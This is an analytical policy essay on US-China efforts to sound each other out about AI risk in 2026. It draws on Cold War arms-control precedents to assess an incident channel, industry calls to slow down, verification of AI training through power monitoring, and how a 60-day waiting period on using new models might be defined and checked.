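Beijing has confirmed neither version. The official Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication about AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. It presents this as Xi's opinion, although it uses the word "agreed" for a plan to map out next steps in the wider relationship, and it does not mention military operations. Xi may well have assented to what Bessent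 described, since it would only extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to other forces. But spoken exchanges can be hard to verify. In 1962 Khrushchev claimed that Arthur Dean had mentioned two to four inspections, Dean denied it, and no document existed to settle the matter.

The Shenzhen meeting does not clearly pass the test as an advance until China describes the same commitment. It did not backfire either, which is a modest success for a meeting held three days after new chip restrictions.

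### Trump's words and his Treasury secretary's proposal

Two days after Bessent and He met in New York, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 24 September, the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg took these events as an early sign that the administration's public stance and private diplomacy did not match.

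Bessent's proposal was not deniable, even though the president was saying one thing while his aide explored another. Deniability requires that the aide's work be secret or that the aide be easy to disown. Bessent is a cabinet secretary, and he described his proposal to reporters and on television. The White House published the result under the president's name within a day of Trump's post, so Trump could no longer claim that the offer had not come from his government. Kennedy, by contrast, could deny his promise about the missiles in Turkey because he had kept it private.

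Trump and Bessent may also disagree less than they seem to. Trump may have been rejecting a global scheme that would put rules on American companies, while Bessent was proposing only that the two governments warn each other, which need not involve such rules. Bessent told CNBC that the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked, which suggests he was not proposing to regulate them. But to warn Beijing in time, Washington would probably have to require American companies to report incidents quickly, and that would itself be a rule.

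The same thing happened in November. On the day Trump spoke to NBC about minimum guardrails, he also told the other leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed global regulation that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump attacks rules in front of many governments and accepts modest arrangements with Xi too regularly for confusion alone to be the cause.

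The harm that Trump's public words did in Beijing depends on what Chinese officials already expected. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they first thought it 50% likely that Trump supported an incident channel and would let it operate. They thought Bessent 90% likely to propose one if Trump supported it, and 40% likely if he did not, perhaps because Bessent wanted something to announce at the summit. After the proposal, their estimate of Trump's support should rise to 69%. Now suppose they thought Trump 60% likely to write his post if he supported the channel, to please voters who dislike regulation, and 90% likely if he did not. After the post, their estimate should fall to 60%. The post lowers their estimate by less than the proposal raised it, because they would expect Trump to talk like that in either case.

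The gap between Trump's words and Bessent's does little for deniability and mostly gives Trump an easy way out of the channel. He can say that he never wanted guardrails, and few of his supporters would object. An official in Beijing who later has to decide whether to report an embarrassing accident in a Chinese laboratory will take that into account. Bessent's manner does not help either. In the interview in which he announced the agreement on military AI, he also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them.

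### Public calls to slow down as possible trial balloons

People in the American AI industry proposed limits while the two governments discussed warnings. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. At the Security Council on 23 September he proposed that countries begin with small agreements everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to check each other's commitments, and then create a global system of alerts. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the same meeting that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again.

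There is little sign that any government was behind these calls. The White House could easily disown all of these people, and it did. Trump had attacked global schemes the day before Amodei spoke, and Bessent had already placed the responsibility for slowing down on the companies. The employees' employers could disown them too. Bessent had proposed his alert system to He three days before the Security Council met, so it probably did not come from Amodei's, although the two are very similar.

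The industry was also divided over the calls, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publicly disagreed with Amodei and Altman that same week. A Chinese analyst could therefore learn from the debate what some American companies would tolerate, but very little about what Washington would accept. Senator Hart's questions in Geneva in 1982 were a similarly poor guide to Washington's position.

Chinese officials also had reason to ask who would gain. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, while many of the leading Chinese companies publish theirs for anyone to download. Roytburg observes that a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the demands for extensive testing and verification. Pakistan's foreign minister warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation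 Organization, which China launched in July with 29 countries. The minister was speaking for Pakistan, but the warning suited China, which did not have to issue it itself.

Xi did not take up the idea of slowing down in his published remarks in Washington or Shenzhen. He spoke of human control and of coordination on security risks, which does not commit China to any particular pace. The more specific Chinese messages were complaints about American trade and technology restrictions, made in Geneva, in the November video call and in the *China Daily* editorial. Beijing seems to be signaling that it will talk about risks in any case, but that it expects movement on those restrictions before it discusses anything that would hold back its own companies. This may be only an opening position, but it is more than Washington has offered in response to the industry's proposals.

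By the test used here, the public calls have had no effect on relations between the two governments. Amodei's latest proposal could have an effect if it became law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he asked for American legislation that would include outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules to suit themselves. If Congress passed it anyway, the United States would be slowing its own companies before China had agreed to anything, much as Kennedy gave up atmospheric tests in June 1963 before the Moscow talks began. Chinese officials would then have a costly signal to respond to.

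## What would have to hold for these methods to work on AI

The American and Soviet cases suggest six conditions that make a sounding more likely to help. Every sounding that backfired lacked at least one of them, but so did some that succeeded. Kennedy's promise about the missiles in Turkey worked with nothing in writing, and the scientists who argued about missile defence had no instrument that could settle the matter.

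| Condition | Case behind it | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A messenger close enough to power | Robert Kennedy spoke for the president, and Nitze did not | Treasury officials qualify, but most people who understand the technology do not |
| Exact terms in writing | The inspection number that Dean and Khrushchev disputed | The two governments use different names even for their dialogue |
| Someone at home who can carry the idea upward | Velikhov's access to Gorbachev | Nobody in Beijing is publicly known to play this part |
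| A claim that instruments can check | The seismic stations in Kazakhstan | Partly possible for training at known sites |
| Little to gain from exposing the sounding | The Soviet letters of November 1983 | Doubtful, since either side could embarrass the other |
| Enough time | Eight years from Udaipur to the ABM Treaty | Months, for anything tied to particular models |

### Knowledge in the companies, authority in the ministries

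Staff at the companies that build the leading AI models know things that no ministry does. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat writing about the planned talks for ChinaTalk in September 2026, suggests that governments publicly ask these people what they need from the other country, as Washington did before it set up the Board of Trade. *AI Dialogue with China*, published in May by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is harsher, complaining that Beijing had sent diplomats without technical training to the earlier talks and that Trump was now putting his Treasury secretary in charge.

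An official and a scientist working together would do better than either alone. The official could send the other government a written question, and the scientist could tell him what the answer meant. Dobrynin had this kind of help in 1971, and Kissinger did not. A company scientist is a poor messenger on his own, because the listener cannot tell whether he is describing what would be safe or what would suit his employer.

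A retired politician can also serve as an unofficial channel. In late 1989, months after the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Nixon travelled to Beijing on a nominally fact-finding trip. President George H. W. Bush's administration had banned high-level visits, but Bush approved the trip, and Nixon reportedly brought the Chinese leader, Deng Xiaoping, a personal message from him. Shi adds in *As US-China ties hit new lows, are diplomatic backchannels still effective?* that analysts doubt such contacts would be as effective now that the two countries no longer share a rival. AI may partly replace that shared rival, since both governments fear attacks by groups that neither controls.

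It is harder to say who would take an idea to a country's leaders. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites an observation that the Shanghai AI Laboratory tests its models for severe risks using methods similar to American and British ones, although Chinese companies had not adopted such tests systematically. Researchers who run similar tests can understand each other's results, but that does not mean Xi will listen to them.

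In Washington the difficulty is scepticism. Kimmel asked seven former officials who had taken part in US-China dialogues, and six people involved in unofficial AI talks, to rate twelve possible topics. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more hopeful about nearly everything. Thirteen people from one diplomat's contacts make a tiny sample, but the result is believable, since the officials who receive proposals from scientists' meetings will have seen many such proposals fail.

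### What experts can safely tell each other

*Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) describes two ways in which unofficial talks about AI can do harm. Participants may pass on know-how. For example, some techniques that make a model follow instructions more safely also make it more useful, including to an army. Participants may also reveal how capable their country's models are, either deliberately, to build trust, or by accident while discussing where companies are investing. Test results reveal this directly. If an American laboratory reports that its model fails at a certain kind of cyberattack, Chinese defenders learn that they need not worry about it yet. The safer topics on the paper's list include experience with regulation, red lines, and tests of whether a model could evade human oversight.

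Measuring AI also creates a risk of theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model itself. The Americans on the Slava may have taken home clues about a weapon's design, but not the weapon. Because of this risk, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look for checks that protect models, data and code from theft, but many of the technologies they describe do not exist yet.

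Export law further limits what experts can discuss. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, mentions in *Beware delaying public deployment* that the US government used export controls to delay the release of Anthropic's Claude Fable model. American export rules can also apply when someone explains controlled technology to a foreigner, though they generally exempt published information. Experts will therefore mostly have to stick to published methods and small models. This restricts them less than it might seem, because researchers have done some of the most useful recent work on verification with a small model and a single chip.

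### What a joint measurement could show

AI developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips. Using the trained model is called inference. Many proposed limits would restrict training but permit inference, so inspectors would need to tell the two apart without reading the developers' code.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. Software learned that pattern, without any examples of training, and flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training, including training that Kimpson tried to disguise. It also caught all 188 hidden episodes in a day of continuous monitoring, usually within about three seconds.

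The method depends on an honest first recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors record "normal" work, the monitor can learn to ignore training, without any sign that something is wrong. The hosts can control what the inspectors see, as the Soviet doctors did when they chose which photographs to show Meselson. Kimpson also did not test an operator who studies the monitor and adapts to it.

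A meter on a whole building would be less intrusive than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one and found it would detect at least 96% of training runs that nobody tried to hide, with a false alarm in 1% of five-minute readings. At that rate an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, so inspectors would have to look for repeated alarms. The best disguise hid much of the training from single readings, but in small trials it needed two to four times as much computing for the same result.

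Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place. The same three researchers found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that a power reading alone gives only a loose upper bound on the undeclared work a machine could have done. They found that letting inspectors rerun some of the declared work could tighten this bound considerably, but that requires more access.

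All of this applies to sites that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) judge that satellites can find most data centres with the computing power of 10,000 or more H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive appearance. Public sources trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and they expect that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a closer search. They think nobody can rule out even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government tries to hide it. They did not consider how the United States and China would check each other.

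Limits on AI research would be harder still to verify. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, came from work on fewer than eight H100 chips, too few for a satellite to find. Scher works for an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, so he has little reason to exaggerate the difficulties, yet he is unsure how well countries could verify such limits. Of the 28 possible methods he lists, those closest to ready rely on people, such as rewards for whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Baker and colleagues also find these methods the simplest to start, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

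A joint trial modelled on the one in Kazakhstan is still feasible. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that Washington and Beijing begin by exchanging the locations of major data centres. Each could then open one small site to the other's scientists, who would install a meter and guess from its readings when the hosts were training a model. Accurate guesses would show that the meter works in a rival's building, but not that the rival has no other sites.

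Verifying a full treaty would require far more. The draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would keep inspectors in large data centres continuously and require owners to switch off any chips the inspectors could not adequately check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds chip-factory inspections and records that track each chip from its maker onward.

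Joint tests of AI models have a discouraging record even among friendly countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists three joint exercises by national AI safety institutes between November 2024 and July 2025. The United States did not take part in the third, and the international network has published no joint exercises since.

### How much time there is

Nuclear weapons changed slowly enough that the scientists' case against missile defence was still relevant when the two governments signed a treaty. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, warned that measures tied to what AI could do at the time would go out of date within months.

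The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how time could also undermine an agreement already in place. Suppose that two countries pause, with one six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up, which gives the leader a year to notice and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the follower could catch up faster if it resumed later. After 24 months, it would need only 5.7 months. As the warning time shrinks, the two countries need more monitoring to deter a breach, and in month 19 of Gan's example the monitoring starts to cost more than the pause is worth to them. If monitoring costs half as much, this happens in month 32, and if it costs twice as much, the agreement never makes sense.

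The number of months depends on Gan's assumptions, which describe a scenario, not measured conditions in either country. The direction of the result is more reliable, and is a reason to develop cheap checks before an agreement starts. A scientists' meeting should therefore start with instruments, which take years to perfect, and leave a list of dangerous models to the end.

### Sounding out a waiting period

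In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presents the 60-to-90-day wait as a speed limit on using new models to build later ones.

The wait would slow progress less than one might expect, because a company would continue its research with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that it would delay superintelligence by about four months in total. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a similar delay for AI that could do nearly all office work. Both estimates use the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

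Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). If the United States alone waited four months, it could lose up to about 60% of that lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because slower American progress would also leave Chinese companies with less to learn from or steal, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues. If both countries waited, the gap might hardly change, which is the main reason to ask Beijing to wait too.

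To learn whether Beijing objects to the principle, a senator or a recently retired official could float a **trial balloon** by publishing an article proposing that companies in both countries wait 60 days. It would be encouraging if a Chinese government adviser published detailed questions about the proposal. That would show that Beijing did not mind its own experts discussing the idea, but not what terms it would accept.

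Amodei's essay has already tested the idea in public to some extent, though not on behalf of the government, and it shows how a trial balloon can mislead. The proposed law would impose 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic itself promises only 14 as an experiment, a number that could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A Chinese reader might conclude that American companies would really accept only 14 days, much as Khrushchev seized on the lowest inspection figure in circulation. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China while keeping the export controls on chips, so an official in Beijing would see a limit with nothing offered in return. The speaker faces suspicion at home too. When Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI in June, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon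 start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* doubted that the call was genuine.

The term "waiting period" is easy to misunderstand. Governments and companies have recently delayed the public release of models, so a listener could assume the Americans mean a delay in release. Under Amodei's rule, a company could sell a new model to the public on the first day, as long as its own researchers did not use it to build the next one. If a company only delayed release, it could still use the model internally the whole time.

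**A deniable proposal.** An official close to Bessent could hand one of He Lifeng's aides an unsigned page and call it a personal idea. The page might read:

> For 60 days after a company finishes training a model, it will not use that model to design, train or improve another. This applies if the model scores at least five points higher on an agreed index than the best model the company already uses for such work. The company may still test the new model.

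The official would ask which words Beijing would change and what it would want in exchange. A useful positive reply would be a page returned with Chinese amendments, which would show that somebody with authority had studied the terms, though it would not prove that Chinese companies would comply. The note should give one number rather than a range, since each side tends to remember the end of a range that suits it.

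Writing the terms down exposes faults that people would miss in conversation. Under the invented text above, a company could avoid a wait by improving its models two points at a time, because each would be only two points better than the last. To close this loophole, the note would have to compare each model with the one in use when the previous wait ended. The third two-point improvement would then be six points ahead and would trigger a wait.

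The starting date matters as much as the number of days. Suppose a company finishes a model's main training run on 1 March, finishes refining it on 15 April and releases it on 1 June.

| The 60 days start with | They end on | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the main run, 1 March | 30 April | Only 15 days remain once the model is finished |
| The end of refinement, 15 April | 14 June | Companies often go on training a model after they start using it |
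| Public release, 1 June | 31 July | The count never starts for a model the company keeps to itself |

The earliest and latest end dates are 92 days apart, which is longer than the wait. The period in Anthropic's own promise, quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), runs from "after training", which leaves the same doubt about the start date. Ruhl suggested that the two countries notify each other of major training runs. A notice that a run had ended would let both sides count from the same day.

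The two governments could also disagree about which models count. Anthropic's promise covers models that advance "the frontier of capabilities". If that means the best in the world, Chinese companies that are seven months behind would almost never have to wait, and Beijing could easily accept a rule that bound only Americans. If it means the best each company has built, every company would wait, and China could see the rule as a way to keep it in second place. Models that anyone can download create another gap, because a Chinese company might wait 60 days before using its own new model while a rival downloaded it and started work at once.

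Either government could gain from exposing the note. Beijing could announce that Washington had privately offered to hold back American companies, weeks after Trump told other leaders that he opposed global rules. Washington could do the same to Beijing. Nitze's government limited the damage in 1983 by warning its allies first, and an American official with such a note would be wise to tell a few legislators and company heads about its contents.

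Scientists could meet to discuss whether anyone could check the wait, a question officials cannot answer. The current probe would not help much, because a model that writes code for its successor is doing inference and from outside looks much like a model answering customers. Inspectors would need to see the content of the work or a record of who used the model. AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside a company could learn to recognise AI research. Scher thinks a company could easily add such research to the uses it already screens for, but would find it very hard to prove to foreigners that its screening covered every copy of the model.

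A joint trial could establish how large a breach a filter would reveal. To take invented numbers, suppose a company runs a million sessions a day with a new model, and a filter catches 95% of forbidden research and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. If 1,000 sessions are forbidden research, the filter flags 950 of them and 9,990 innocent ones, so an inspector who opened a flagged session would find a breach about 9% of the time. The daily number of flags would rise only from 10,000 to 10,940. If the company breaks the rule on a large scale and 200,000 sessions are forbidden research, the filter flags 198,000 sessions, or about 20% of the total, and the breach would be obvious.

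The scientists would also have to agree on what counts as forbidden research. Using the new model to look for flaws in the old one is safety work, but it might also improve the next model. AI Futures Project suggests exempting testing and safety research only if the exemption does not make the rule too easy to evade.

A successful trial would prove that the filter worked on the hosts' own records and that both governments had allowed the experiment, but it would not commit either government to the wait. To avoid another misunderstanding like the one over the black boxes, any report from the meeting should state at the top, in both languages, that the signers speak only for themselves.

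The three methods would work best in the reverse of the order most governments would choose. Scientists could go first, agreeing on what "training" and "use" mean without making anyone an offer. Officials could then pass a precise note. Another public appeal would add little after Amodei's, unless it came from someone the White House was clearly reluctant to disown.

### Objections to talking

Many people in Washington suspect that China wants talks mainly to gain time. Kimmel describes this view and partly shares it, adding that both governments may want a dialogue only to look responsible or to avoid binding rules. But talks cause delay only if a government puts something off while they continue. American companies have kept building through 2026, and Washington has kept tightening its chip rules. Washington can also set a deadline for a sounding. If the unsigned page has brought no reply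 in six weeks, Washington loses little by carrying on as before, though silence need not mean refusal.

The suspicion that talks are a cover for spying is better founded. Jeannette Chu, one of the former officials Chow quotes in favour of dialogue, spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and even of "how to exploit" them. It is unclear whether learning more about each other would make the two countries safer. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which greater openness about capabilities makes a technology race more dangerous, and a later one in which it does so only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Many people believe AI is that kind of race. Talks about methods of checking reveal less than talks about scores, so they are the better place to start.

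Critics also point out that unofficial experts cannot commit their governments. That is true, but the experts in the example only have to produce a page of definitions and a measurement that an official can use. Their lack of authority makes the meeting useless only if no official is waiting for the page. Organisers should therefore ask beforehand who will read the result in each capital, and should probably cancel if nobody can say.

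R Street argues that Washington should talk to China but sign no agreement. One of its examples is the 1922 agreement in which the main naval powers limited their battleships by tonnage. Japan announced in 1934 that it was leaving, and the others had planned their fleets around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The other example is the secret Soviet biological weapons programme. R Street concludes that limits put whoever keeps them at a disadvantage when cheating is hard to detect, and that nothing in AI is as easy to count as tonnage.

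This is a good argument against signing a binding waiting period now, because nobody can yet verify compliance across a whole country, but it is weaker as a general rule. The biological weapons ban had no routine inspections, so we can't infer much from its failure about agreements that have them. Chips differ from naval tonnage, but only a few companies make the most advanced ones, and inspectors can count them. A waiting period is also easier to abandon than a naval limit, because a country that found its rival cheating could deploy its newest model the same day, whereas a battleship took years to build.

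Kimmel's example from 2015 is a better warning. During Xi's visit to Washington, the United States and China agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages" to their companies. Neither government trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last. A rule against using a model "to improve" its successors would have the same problem unless scientists had already agreed on which uses count as improvement.

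Governments can also limit themselves without signing an agreement, as Bush and Gorbachev did with nuclear weapons at sea in 1991. Washington and Beijing could each ask their companies to wait 60 days. Each government would publish the definition it was using and drop the request if the other's companies did not follow. Each would still have to take much of the other's conduct on trust, but the most a country could lose before it noticed a problem would be a small part of the seven-month gap.
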